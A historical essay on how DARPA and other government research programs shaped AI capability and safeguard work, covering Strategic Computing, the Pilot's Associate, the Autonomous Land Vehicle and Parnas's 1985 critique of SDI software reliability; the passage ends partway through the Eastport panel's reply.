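# How government research funding programs shaped which AI capabilities and safeguards got built

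## How a government research program works

Governments have paid for a large share of artificial intelligence (AI) research since the field was young. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of public support for computing, credits the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) with most American AI funding from the 1960s through the 1990s. DARPA was founded in 1958 within the Department of Defense and has few researchers of its own. It pays universities and companies to do research in programs that last a few years, each run by one official.

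When one agency controls that much of a field's money, its goals may determine what researchers build and what they leave out, such as ways to check that a system works properly before anyone relies on it. The two questions about a program are therefore whether its money changed what researchers built and whether any of it paid for safeguards.

It can be hard to show that a funding agency steered a field. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman wrote the standard history of DARPA's AI work in the 1980s. According to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, they concluded that an organization of DARPA's size can rarely make a technology work before its time, and does best by exploiting whatever is already maturing. If they are right, an agency that seems to have steered a field may only have picked the direction in which the field was already moving.

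### The life of a DARPA program

A program starts with a program manager, the official who designs it, picks the teams and can redirect or stop their work. Joshua Elliott, a DARPA program manager from 2017 to 2023, described the process in the Statecraft interview *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. Candidates for the job are interviewed mainly on a program they propose, though he estimates that nine in ten end up running a modified version of it or a different program. They have four to six years in the job. The manager develops an idea into a plan and pitches it to the agency's leadership. Once the plan is approved, the manager has a budget and wide freedom in using it.

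The manager then issues a solicitation, a public document that states the program's goals and invites proposals. In the 1960s and 1970s, managers often skipped this step and telephoned a researcher whose work they liked. Later contracting laws pushed them toward published notices and open bidding, as the Good Science Project recounts. As a result, there is usually a written record of what the agency asked for in programs since then.

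The solicitation divides the work into technical areas, each with its own teams and goals. Within an area, several teams often work on the same problem using different methods. Elliott's program, Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), aimed to develop AI that could follow the dynamics of a small human team well enough to coach it. Teams in one technical area built the AI agents, and a second area covered cognitive, psychological and social science. In the third, a single team built a test bed inside a virtual game, designed the experiments and evaluated the results, so that the people building the agents did not evaluate their own work.

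The teams then work toward milestones, which are measurable results due by set dates. Elliott brought all the teams together every six months, sometimes as many as 200 people, and spent whole days at their sites reviewing their work. He reported to his own superiors about once a year. A manager who watches this closely can drop a team that falls behind or change what the others are doing. Elliott had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on older language-processing software for extracting cause-and-effect knowledge. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of that software with one, which did the job as well or better on the first pass. He considers this a technical failure on his part because he had not anticipated the models. Researchers on an ordinary grant could have chosen to make the same switch, but nobody could have ordered them to.

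The last step is transition, when an armed service, a company or another funder starts using the results. Elliott thinks this takes a different kind of person from the one who devises programs, someone willing to approach a great many offices in the bureaucracy. DARPA has an advantage that many research agencies lack, because the military is a customer with a large budget and a clear mission. Safeguards also need a customer, since a tool that exposes a system's faults won't be adopted unless someone with a budget wants to know about them.

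### Grants, prizes and government laboratories

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research, mostly at universities, and researchers propose the problems. *Merit Review* (2025), by a former chair of the agency's board, explains that experts in the discipline judge each proposal on intellectual merit and "broader impacts", meaning its benefit to society, while NSF's program officers oversee the process. The calls are broad, and *MPS Chemistry Research Programs (MPS Chem)* (2026) tells applicants that they "need not promise a near-term product, deployment, or commercial outcome". Awards in that year's round can run for up to five years, according to *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding* (Jamison, 2026).

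Under this system, a researcher can propose work on safeguards that no official thought of, but reviewers still have to see its value. In a survey for the National Science Board's *National Science Foundation Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025), 96 percent of respondents found the intellectual merit criterion clear, but only 53 percent found the broader impacts criterion clear. An applicant whose case rests on preventing harm has to argue it largely under broader impacts.

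NSF has also become slightly more like DARPA. After a 43-day government shutdown and deep staff cuts, it gave its program officers more room to decide quickly. Inside Higher Ed (2025) reported that proposals now need only two reviews, one of which may be internal, instead of the usual three or more. Giving officials more discretion does not necessarily lead to worse choices. Goldstein and Kearney studied internal records of ARPA-E, an energy agency modeled on DARPA, and found that its program directors favored proposals that divided the expert reviewers and that reviewers described as creative, with no significant loss of short-term performance. This may not hold over twenty years or in AI.

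A prize program pays after the work is done rather than before. The sponsor announces a goal and a sum, entrants choose their own methods and cover their own costs, and only winners are paid. DARPA's races for driverless vehicles are the best-known example in AI. Prizes work well when it is easy to tell whether the goal has been met, but there is no obvious point at which the evidence is sufficient to show that a vehicle will be safe in traffic.

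The state can also employ researchers directly. A government institute keeps expertise within government and can run tests that rival laboratories trust, as the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology) did with DARPA for speech recognition. But the range of work it can do depends on whom it can hire on public salaries.

### The Heilmeier questions

In a DARPA program teams bid on what the manager has asked for, so a great deal depends on how the manager thought about the problem beforehand. The agency structures that thinking with a list of questions from George Heilmeier, an electronics engineer who directed it from 1975 to 1977. In substance, the eight questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* are these:

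1. What is the program trying to achieve, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in the approach, and why should it work?
4. Who would care if it succeeded, and what would change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which midterm and final "exams" will show whether it has worked?

The wording has changed over the years. In an interview for DARPA (2007), Heilmeier remembered the question about who would care as one about national security, and the one about risks as including a plan to reduce them. None of the eight questions is about whether the finished system will behave acceptably once people depend on it. A manager can raise that under "risks", but next to cost and schedule, the word more naturally suggests the risk that the research fails. ARPA-H (2024), the American health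 research agency, adopted the list and added questions, including one about cost and accessibility for all users. Managers there have to answer a question about access, but DARPA's list doesn't require a comparable answer about safety.

The exams a program sets do much to determine which research gets done, as an early speech program shows. Lawrence Roberts, then head of DARPA's computing office, started Speech Understanding Research in 1971 with $3 million a year for five years. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words from any speaker, but his advisers recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, from a limited number of people in a quiet room. Noisy rooms and open-ended conversation were outside the target from the start. Teams also had little to gain from spending money on getting the machine to flag words it had probably misheard.

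Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY system came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But nobody had worked out the details of the tests at the outset, so researchers and DARPA managers disagreed about whether the program had met its goals. The agency ended it without funding the five-year follow-up that Roberts had planned. When DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984, managers and researchers agreed on the tests in advance. The most successful techniques then spread quickly from team to team, though the National Research Council noted that the arrangement may also have narrowed the range of approaches. Precise tests help a field see what works, but they also give teams little reason to work on anything the tests don't measure.

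### American AI funding before 1983

The first money for AI was a private grant of $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. The Air Force, through the RAND Corporation, paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic and that many people regard as the first successful AI program. In 1962 DARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office, which funded AI on a much larger scale and built up large groups at Carnegie, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. Its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, justified AI as a key to better military command and control, but in practice he left the researchers alone. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

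That freedom shrank from 1969 on. Roberts gave AI its own budget line, which brought demands for interim reports and tangible results. That same year, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to a military function. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a harsh survey of AI to Britain's science research council, and the Pentagon set up a panel to examine DARPA's program. Heilmeier became director soon afterward and, by his account, found AI researchers who expected money without proposals. He offered to keep funding their basic research if they also worked on some near-term military problems, such as identifying a Morse code operator from the rhythm of the keying and picking out submarines in sonar traces. He judged the results of both reasonably successful. Researchers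 saw the new regime differently. In Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, the computer scientist Les Earnest said of milestones in basic research that "there's no way to schedule discoveries."

The damage was limited. DARPA's funding for the three big university centers did not fall by much. Robotics lost funding, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute because it had committed heavily to the field. But AI as a whole grew steadily through the decade, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM. The demand for relevance changed what researchers had to promise more than it changed their numbers. By 1981 the Pentagon's civilian science advisers ranked AI second among the technologies most likely to transform defense in the 1990s, according to War on the Rocks. Two years later DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year program with a planned budget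 of $1 billion.

### Capability, assurance and alignment

Capability work is research meant to make AI systems able to do more. HARPY is a plain example.

Assurance means both evidence that a system will behave acceptably in use and the research that produces that evidence. In the 1970s a Stanford team built MYCIN, a program that applied hand-written rules to help physicians diagnose blood infections. The team also wrote TEIRESIAS, a companion program that showed users the basis of MYCIN's reasoning, so a doctor who saw which rule led to a diagnosis had some chance of catching a mistake.

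Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It became a separate research problem once systems learned their behavior from data, because nobody directly specifies what such a system will pursue. One alignment method is to have people rate a language model's answers and then train the model toward the answers they prefer.

People dispute the line between capabilities and safeguards because the same research often contributes to both. TEIRESIAS made MYCIN's rules easier to inspect and also easier to extend. Training on human ratings brought language models closer to what users wanted, which also made them products that companies could sell. ASIST is harder to classify because a machine that coaches a team has to infer what people believe and want and predict what they will do next. An assistant needs some of that skill to serve its user's intentions, and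 a system built to manipulate people would need it too.

The dispute over what counts as safety research affects budgets. If everything that makes a system more reliable counts, an agency can report heavy spending on safety while funding only work it would have funded anyway. But a very strict definition excludes testing and explanation tools that users plainly need. The program's title is a poor guide under either definition. The criteria used to score the teams are more informative, because a team can raise some scores only by making the system do more, and others only by showing where it fails.

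### Four questions for comparing programs

The solicitation is the first place to look for a program's goal, but it is a sales document as well as a plan. *ARPA and SCI* reports that people at DARPA could not think of a single Strategic Computing document that a historian could take at face value when Roland and Shiman asked them to name one. The list of teams that the manager paid is a useful check on the stated goal.

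Teams under review every six months will work on whatever the program's reviewers measure, so a goal such as "trustworthy" has little effect until someone attaches a test to it.

The timing of an agency's funding for assurance research matters almost as much as the amount. Researchers who start alongside the system's builders can still change the design. Those who start after the system exists can test it and report what they find, but by then changing the design may cost more than anyone will pay.

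Any assessment of what a program left behind after its funding ended depends heavily on when it is made. In 1976, Speech Understanding Research looked like a failure to some of its own managers. One of its projects at Carnegie Mellon had used a statistical method from outside mainstream AI, and two of the students there, James and Janet Baker, later founded a company based on that work. Their dictation software, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, went on sale in 1997.

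## DARPA's Strategic Computing program, 1983 to 1993

Strategic Computing was only partly a reply to Japan, though people often describe it that way. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to develop a "Fifth Generation" of computers with human-like intelligence. Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in memory chips. But Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, show that Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, was already seeking a large increase in research money when Japan made its announcement. He thought that chip design, computer architecture and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that tight budgets in the 1970s had left university researchers with too little to do.

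Kahn and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981 to 1985, went to Japan to judge the threat. They came back believing the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. By his own account, Cooper still used the threat "unabashedly" in Congress. Congress needed little persuading. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan and should spend well over the $50 million it was requesting for the first year. President Reagan signed the appropriation that December.

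DARPA planned to spend $1 billion on Strategic Computing, more than its computing office had spent in its first two decades. It added this money to its existing computing budget, so it did not have to cut researchers' existing grants to fund the program.

### The dispute between Kahn and Cooper

Kahn wanted to fund what he called a technology base of better chips, faster computers and general-purpose AI software. He thought useful products would follow, but that nobody could predict which ones or when. He compared demanding such predictions to asking Lewis and Clark to describe the West before they set out. In his first proposal, in September 1982, he requested roughly $650 million to $730 million over six years and left most military uses to a later program.

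Cooper, an engineer who had directed NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, had discussed the idea with members of Congress and their aides, who liked it but told him that a request of this size needed a clear payoff. He wanted specific military products with target dates, and intermediate results to show whether the work was on course. While Kahn was in the hospital for surgery, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip design expert who had just come from Xerox, rewrite the plan. Kahn agreed to supply the timetables for her version on condition that it carried no author's name.

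The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), centers on three applications, one for each armed service. The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle, the Air Force a "Pilot's Associate" to help fighter pilots, and the Navy a battle management system for its commanders. Kahn had originally suggested an underwater vehicle, but the Navy already had its own secret programs in that field.

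### How the applications would pull the research

DARPA meant the applications to "pull" the rest of the research. Each application set requirements for functions such as vision or speech. Those functions determined how powerful the computers had to be, which in turn determined what chips they needed.

The land vehicle shows how this was supposed to work. It had to find its own way across 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers per hour and report what it saw. A university robot of the time needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved down a corridor. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 billion to 100 billion instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 million to 40 million. Conventional machines were improving far too slowly to close that gap, so researchers would have to build parallel computers, which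 divide a job among many processors, and write new vision software to run on them. The computer also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and run on less than a kilowatt, which required better chips.

The vehicle also needed an expert system, a rule-based program like MYCIN, to plan its route. DARPA expected this system to need about 6,500 rules and to apply 7,000 per second. Existing systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second. The other two applications had different requirements. For instance, speech recognition had to work in a noisy cockpit, and the chips in the satellites that would serve battle management had to withstand radiation in space.

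The timetable for vision ran from crude objects in simple terrain in fiscal 1986 to reconnaissance in a changing environment in 1992. The applications started at about the same time as the research they were supposed to depend on, which Roland and Shiman consider one of the plan's main gaps. A contractor designing a vehicle in 1984 could not build it around a computer due several years later, and a vehicle built from existing parts would put little pressure on the research.

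### The budget

DARPA expected the program's first five years to cost about $600 million, but it gave figures only for the first three fiscal years and left 1987 and 1988 open. The table shows planned spending in millions of dollars and each category's share of the column total.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | 6 (12%) | 15 (16%) | 27 (18%) | 48 (16%) |
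| Technology base | 26 (52%) | 50 (53%) | 83 (55%) | 159 (54%) |
| Infrastructure | 16 (32%) | 27 (28%) | 36 (24%) | 79 (27%) |
| Program support | 2 (4%) | 3 (3%) | 4 (3%) | 9 (3%) |
| Total | 50 | 95 | 150 | 295 |

Infrastructure meant computers for the researchers, network connections and services that would manufacture their chip designs quickly. Together with the technology base, it received 81 percent of the money. The applications used to sell the program to Congress received 16 percent, slightly less than the 19 percent in Kahn's May 1983 draft. Cooper won the argument about how to present the program, but most of the early money went where Kahn wanted it, though DARPA expected spending on applications to rise quickly in the late 1980s.

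### Reliability, verification and security in the plan

The budget has no line for assurance. DARPA may have paid for some of it under other lines, but the table doesn't show how much.

The plan does deal with hardware failure. DARPA wanted computers for autonomous vehicles to have "high reliability", with as much redundancy as the application required, but set no acceptable failure rate. It also recognized that some parts of a very large parallel computer were likely to fail. If programmers assigned each task to a particular processor in advance, they would have to recompile the program after a failure. DARPA therefore planned research on software that would assign tasks to whichever processors were available, and the timetable for computer architecture includes a step for adding "recovery strategies". The software was also meant to balance the workload and make the machine faster.

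DARPA's most definite commitment was to radiation resistance. It planned production lines for chips made of gallium arsenide, which tolerates far more radiation than silicon. The lines would process at least 100 wafers a week, and DARPA would test the chips against a written specification.

Software got much less attention of this kind. The plan's seven chapters contain no proposals for formal verification or for research on protecting the systems from intruders or tampering. Its passage on leaks is about research results, which DARPA hoped to keep within American industry by giving companies most of the contracts.

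The nearest thing to a software safeguard was expert systems' ability to show users the reasoning behind a decision. DARPA valued expert systems partly for this ability and planned to improve it. The battle management system would show a commander why it ranked one course of action above another. Like TEIRESIAS's explanations, these might help a user catch a mistake, but they would not show how often the system made mistakes.

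DARPA planned to evaluate the finished applications using the armed services' existing methods. Pilots would fly on instrumented combat ranges with and without the Pilot's Associate, and evaluators would compare how well they fought. This is a sensible way to find out whether the system helps, but it is less informative about rare failures or situations that nobody thought to stage.

DARPA had reasons to worry about such failures. In its plan, the agency predicted that missile defense would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems. It also acknowledged that commanders were concerned about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules for using force can change quickly. The chapters assign no research to that concern. Computer scientists outside DARPA soon attacked the program over reliability.

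### The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate was to be an electronic crew member made up of five cooperating expert systems. They would monitor the aircraft, assess the situation around it, plan the mission, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. The system could also act on its own by prior arrangement, for example by adjusting the controls after damage to a wing.

Air Force scientists in Dayton, Ohio, did most of the planning. One of them, quoted by Roland and Shiman, recalled that the statement of work became "almost philosophical" and had no detailed specifications. He thought the freedom this gave researchers was worth the risk. But verification means checking a system against a specification, so leaving out the details also made the finished system harder to verify.

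Construction began in 1986. The Good Science Project reports that McDonnell Aircraft received $8.8 million for a version that would help pilots attack ground targets, and Lockheed received $13.2 million for one that would help them fight other aircraft. Each company also agreed to cover half the development costs because it expected an advantage in bidding for the much larger Advanced Tactical Fighter contract. DARPA's funding therefore attracted private money, though the companies had such a strong commercial motive that they might have done some of this work anyway.

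In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its system in a cockpit simulation. The system diagnosed and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. The computers took 180 minutes to simulate 30 minutes of flight, so they needed to be six times faster to run in real time. This did not put the project behind schedule. Lockheed had not used the fastest available machines for all of the software, and the planners expected suitable parallel computers by about 1990. The Air Force now hoped to have a system ready for aircraft within three years. A second demonstration, in November 1989, also went well.

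The project failed because the software couldn't recognize certain maneuvers or accurately predict where they would leave the aircraft, and because the expert systems sometimes gave pilots conflicting advice, since each pursued its own objective. Speed had little to do with the failure. Lockheed responded with a "plan and goal graph", which helped the system infer what the pilot was trying to do and fit its advice to that. This is close to what people now call alignment, though Lockheed developed it to fix a practical fault.

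By 1991 it was fairly clear that the Air Force would not field the system. That year its chief engineer, Captain Sheila Banks, and its program manager, Major Carl Lizza, published a list of the technology it still lacked. The list included methods for verifying and validating such systems, and Banks and Lizza wrote that this was "quickly becoming a program issue", five years after construction had begun. Better verification would probably not have been enough to get the system fielded, because it could not do parts of its basic job. But a more capable version would have had the same problem, since the Air Force had no established way to show that pilots could safely rely on it.

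Battle management went better. The Navy set up a test room at its Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor, fed it the same data the headquarters received, and isolated it so that mistakes could not affect real operations. Officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 the system could finish some planning tasks in as little as 90 minutes, down from 15 hours. Its job was easier than that of the Pilot's Associate, and a planning staff presumably had time to review the results, unlike a pilot in combat.

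### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The land vehicle was the most ambitious of the applications and had the weakest support from its intended customer, the Army, whose leaders saw no pressing need for a robotic vehicle and did not commit money to its early development. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official in charge of it, wanted it mainly to push research on computer vision. He asked experienced vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable and, as he told Roland and Shiman, "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected strenuously and he settled for less, but they still considered the schedule too hard.

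In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a 42-month, $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle, with an option for another $6 million. The researchers who were supposed to supply most of the vision software got their contracts later: Carnegie Mellon University in January 1985, MIT in August, and three other teams in 1986. DARPA had also added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one on the original schedule. Roland and Shiman suspect that the agency wanted something to show during congressional budget hearings. Martin Marietta had no time for experimental technology, so it assembled the vehicle mostly from parts it could buy.

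The May test required the vehicle to follow a kilometer of fairly straight paved road. A video camera filmed the route, and software developed at the University of Maryland found the road's edges. The vision program then calculated a line of points along the middle. A second program compared this description of the road with earlier ones. If the new description looked unreliable, or if none arrived, the second program made a substitute from stored data. A third program steered the vehicle along the resulting path.

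The vehicle covered 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 kilometers per hour. It drove 870 meters of that, or 86 percent, under visual control, more than the 75 percent the rules required. The second program overrode the vision system 18 times. DARPA claimed that no earlier autonomous vehicle had gone even a hundredth as fast, but the plan's eventual goal was 60 kilometers per hour.

In November the vehicle had to reach 10 kilometers per hour on a straight stretch, take a sharp curve at 3, stop at a junction, turn around and drive back. Martin Marietta added a laser scanner that measured distances, and the vehicle passed. Under the rules this time, the second program could not override the vision system. That made the test a stricter one of vision, which DARPA wanted to develop, but it also meant that the team gained nothing in the test from a good fallback for when vision failed.

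Roland and Shiman call this pattern "the tyranny of the demonstration". Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had worried that Martin Marietta would be too busy preparing for demonstrations to try out experimental software, so he paid Carnegie Mellon to test it on a smaller robot, where failures mattered less. In a Pittsburgh park, the system had trouble finding the edges of a gray asphalt path and sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, so the researchers marked the path with masking tape.

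The vehicle project changed how vision researchers worked. DARPA had funded the field since the 1970s mainly as laboratory research, but now each team had to deliver working software within two years. DARPA and Martin Marietta also held regular workshops, some lasting five days, where university researchers heard what was going wrong with the vehicle. Many working relationships formed there outlasted the program.

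But the pull was not enough to produce the vision software the vehicle needed. When DARPA planned the second half of the program in 1987, it dropped the goals of reconnaissance in a changing environment and of running three-dimensional vision software at a trillion instructions per second by 1992. Roland and Shiman judge vision the most disappointing part of the AI work. Faster computers could process the camera's images, but nobody had software that could interpret them as quickly and accurately as a person does. DARPA ended the vehicle program in the late 1980s. Carnegie Mellon's smaller effort continued with a series of vehicles named Navlab.

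### From machine intelligence to high-performance computing

Cooper and Kahn both left DARPA in 1985. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which Congress passed that year to reduce the federal deficit, ended the rapid growth in defense spending and disrupted the program's budget.

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over the computing office in November 1987. He doubted that AI would soon produce much and cut its funding sharply. When he left in September 1989, Stephen Squires temporarily replaced him. Squires had run the program's work on parallel computers and later headed the office that continued that work.

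DARPA gradually abandoned machine intelligence as a goal and kept the parts of the program that were working, above all the parallel computers. It called the new effort high-performance computing and directed it at "grand challenges", large scientific problems that need enormous amounts of calculation. This change probably removed some of the need for assurance research. A supercomputer used to model the weather doesn't advise pilots or steer vehicles across a battlefield, so its owners had less reason to pay for the verification methods that Banks and Lizza found missing in 1991.

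### Assessments of the program

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved the promised machine intelligence, although it had some remarkable technical successes. DARPA commissioned their book, argued with them over control of its conclusions, and withdrew its support before they finished. They never got full access to the agency's records, but they interviewed many of the program's participants, most of whom believed it had made a historic contribution to computing.

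Two prominent engineers had doubted the plan from early on. Frederick Brooks had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett had worked on the country's first computerized air defense system. Both served on a Defense Science Board panel that endorsed the program in December 1984, but they recorded their dissent. They did not think AI was as ready as DARPA claimed. Everett thought the armed services needed a better understanding of their own problems more than they needed extra computing power. Brooks feared that a generation of talented young scientists would waste its time on problems nobody could yet solve.

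The history of the land vehicle and the Pilot's Associate largely supports them, as does the program's failed attempt to build a general-purpose expert system that users could adapt to any subject. Companies did find plenty of uses for expert systems built for a single task. Speech recognition, which met the plan's goals, is the main exception within AI.

The Good Science Project is more sympathetic. It argues that the Pilot's Associate was useful within DARPA's portfolio even though it never flew in service, because building it showed researchers which technologies were missing. This argument has some merit, and the 1991 list is good evidence for it. But it could be used to excuse almost any failed project, and it would be more convincing if DARPA had gone on to fund the missing verification research on a similar scale.

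Defenders can also point to the people the program trained. DARPA had identified shortages of specialists in AI and in the design of chip-based systems, and wanted more students and faculty in both fields. Some of the people trained moved into industry, as DARPA had hoped. Martin Marietta, for example, hired many University of Maryland graduates to work on the land vehicle. No one knows how many of these people would have entered the field without the program.

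Parallel computing is the best case for the program's defenders. In 1983 few commercial machines had more than one processor, and those had only a handful. DARPA planned to fund six to eight competing prototypes of general-purpose parallel machines and develop the best two or three, with 1,000 processors as the target. It also funded more specialized designs such as Carnegie Mellon's Warp. The university and Intel later shrank Warp into iWarp, which had a working prototype around 1990.

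DARPA's influence on computing as a whole had limits. Brooks had recommended that the armed services look to powerful microcomputers, which the market was already improving. Kahn, like most computer professionals at the time, had paid little attention to the personal computer, and companies eventually spent far more on developing it than the billion dollars DARPA spent on the program. Highly parallel machines had no comparable market in the early 1980s, so research on them was the part of the program least likely to have happened without DARPA's funding.

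## The dispute over software reliability in 1980s military computing

The best-organized critics of Strategic Computing were computer scientists. In 1981 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center started a mailing list about the danger of nuclear war, and by 1983 it had grown into a nonprofit, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reports that members debated whether to oppose military computing as immoral or only as technically unsound, and that in the early years they mostly made the technical case. Some members had the background to make it, including Severo Ornstein, a founder who had worked early in his career on the same air defense system as Robert Everett, who also doubted the program.

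### The case against automated decisions

Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman wrote the group's assessment of DARPA's plan in 1984, and Computers and People reprinted a version in 1985. They objected to relying on machines for critical military decisions, but not to military projects as such or to research on faster computers.

DARPA reasoned that faster weapons left commanders less time, so they had to depend more on computers. But existing computers followed inflexible logic and coped badly with surprises, which were becoming more common in war. People handled surprises better but could not keep up without help, so the armed services needed machines that could deal with the unexpected. The critics thought DARPA had overlooked the possibility that in some situations neither a person nor a computer may be able to decide reliably, and that a more capable computer would then only give policymakers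 a false sense of security.

The critics' main doubt was whether anyone could turn common sense into rules for an expert system. Someone who gives a friend directions to a house doesn't mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tires, because the friend will know what to do. Nobody can list all of this background knowledge in advance, and without it a system was liable to react strangely to events its designers had not foreseen.

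Critics cited false alarms from American missile warning systems. A moonrise set off one alarm and a flock of geese another. A failing chip put random numbers into a message reporting how many missiles were on their way, and an operator loaded a training tape on the wrong drive. Each time, people used their judgment and stepped in before anyone launched missiles in response.

These cases are good evidence for keeping people involved, but they have less to do with AI than the critics' argument about common sense does. A bad chip or the wrong tape could mislead any kind of system, and people prevented disaster because they had time to check. The argument is therefore strongest for missile defense, where there might be no time, and much weaker for something like the Navy's planning system at Pearl Harbor. The claim about common sense is also weaker now, because language models have picked up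 a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing it down as rules, though this doesn't guarantee that they will behave well in situations unlike any in their training.

### Replies from DARPA and its supporters

Officials had described the role of computers in different ways before the critique appeared. In March 1984, according to an Electronic News report that Newman (1984) reposted online, the Pentagon told Congress that people and computers would work as "collaborators" in controlling complex weapons. A month later, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, testified before a Senate panel on space-based lasers. The witnesses acknowledged that the lasers might have to fire before the White House could make a decision. When Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, Cooper replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake."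 Biden told Cooper he didn't want him running the program.

A person working with a computer can catch some of its errors, but if the computer acts alone, someone has to establish beforehand that it will act correctly.

DARPA's best answer to doubts about reliability was already in its plan, which argued that inflexible programs failed when something unexpected happened, so more intelligent ones should be safer. That was a reasonable prediction in 1984, but the Pilot's Associate, which gave pilots conflicting advice, later provided little support for it.

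In *Strategic computing at DARPA*, published in July 1985, Mark Stefik, an AI researcher at the Xerox center where the critics' group began, judged the program ambitious and "basically sound", though perhaps overscheduled and unclear in its definitions. These criticisms concerned how DARPA ran the program, whereas Ornstein, Smith and Suchman objected to what the military would do with the results. Jon Jacky, who wrote against both of the big military computing programs of the time, was less impressed by such defenses. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, he calls the Defense Department's responses "blustering" and accuses sympathetic computer scientists of evasion. As a participant in the dispute, he was hardly a neutral judge of it.

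### The Strategic Defense Initiative

The other program was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which grew out of a March 1983 speech in which President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". SDI's planners hoped to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, using sensors and weapons on the ground and in orbit. Software would have to detect an attack, predict the missiles' paths, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which targets had been hit.

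SDI was formally separate from Strategic Computing, with its own organization and budget. People who had run Strategic Computing insisted that the two programs had nothing to do with each other, according to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*. But DARPA's plan for Strategic Computing had used missile defense as an example, and SDI's advisers hoped to use the faster computers that Strategic Computing was developing.

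### Parnas's argument

David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent years on programs for military aircraft, joined SDI's panel on computing for battle management in 1985. Battle management was the part of the system that would coordinate sensors and weapons. He told The New York Times (1985) that he had reached his conclusions after the panel's first meeting. He resigned on June 28 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. He was still a consultant to the Navy and said he had no general objection to weapons work.

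*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. A bridge designer can use the mathematics of continuous functions, in which a small change in the load produces a small change in the result. Software isn't continuous, so one wrong character can drastically change what a program does. Computer hardware isn't continuous either, but it consists of many copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. A large program has an enormous number of possible states and little repetition, so nobody can check them all.

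Programmers rely on trial and error. They test a program, release it once they find new errors only slowly, and repair it as users report problems. Parnas argued that SDI would make each of these steps impossible.

The programmers of a missile defense system would not know its requirements. Software that aims weapons has to make assumptions about the targets, and the Soviet Union could change its warheads and decoys on the day of the attack. Nor could anyone predict which sensors, computers and communication links would survive long enough to be useful. In David Parnas's experience, programs had kept working after parts failed only where the failures were predictable, rare and independent of one another, and where the system had spare capacity and flexible deadlines, and none of these conditions would hold in a nuclear war.

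Developers of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) could not test the system realistically, because that would have required something like a full Soviet attack. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software needed ground tests and then flights under conditions close to battle, and errors still turned up in combat.

Programmers would also have no chance to repair missile defense software in use, because an attack would be over before they could find an error. Parnas thought that military software became reliable only through repairs in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam programmers left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers.

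He also explained why newer methods would not help. Researchers could prove that some programs met their specifications, but the ones he had seen were well under 500 lines long and did well-defined mathematical tasks. A program can also meet its specification and still miss the warheads if the specification describes the wrong kind of decoy.

Parnas was harsher about AI. Developers of expert systems took rules from human specialists and added a new one whenever they found a case the existing rules did not cover. He thought this usually produced a program that nobody understood well enough to predict. For some of SDI's problems there were no specialists to ask, because no one had experience telling warheads from decoys in flight.

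Parnas concluded from all this that nobody could ever be confident the system would work. This claim is narrower than saying the system was certain to fail, and much easier to defend. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, answered in a July 1985 draft, *Computing for SDI*, that "there is no law of computer science" against verifying even the most complex programs. He was right, and researchers later verified programs far larger than any Parnas had seen. But even a bigger proof cannot establish what the enemy will do, so Parnas's point about specifications still holds.

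### The Eastport panel's reply

The panel that Parnas had left reported in December. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that suitable battle management software was within reach of technology that could be ready in several years. It conceded a surprising amount on the way there:

- Software of this size would certainly contain errors.
- Short of a war, nobody could test the whole system.
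- Neither program proofs nor AI nor automatic programming would be enough to make the software reliable.
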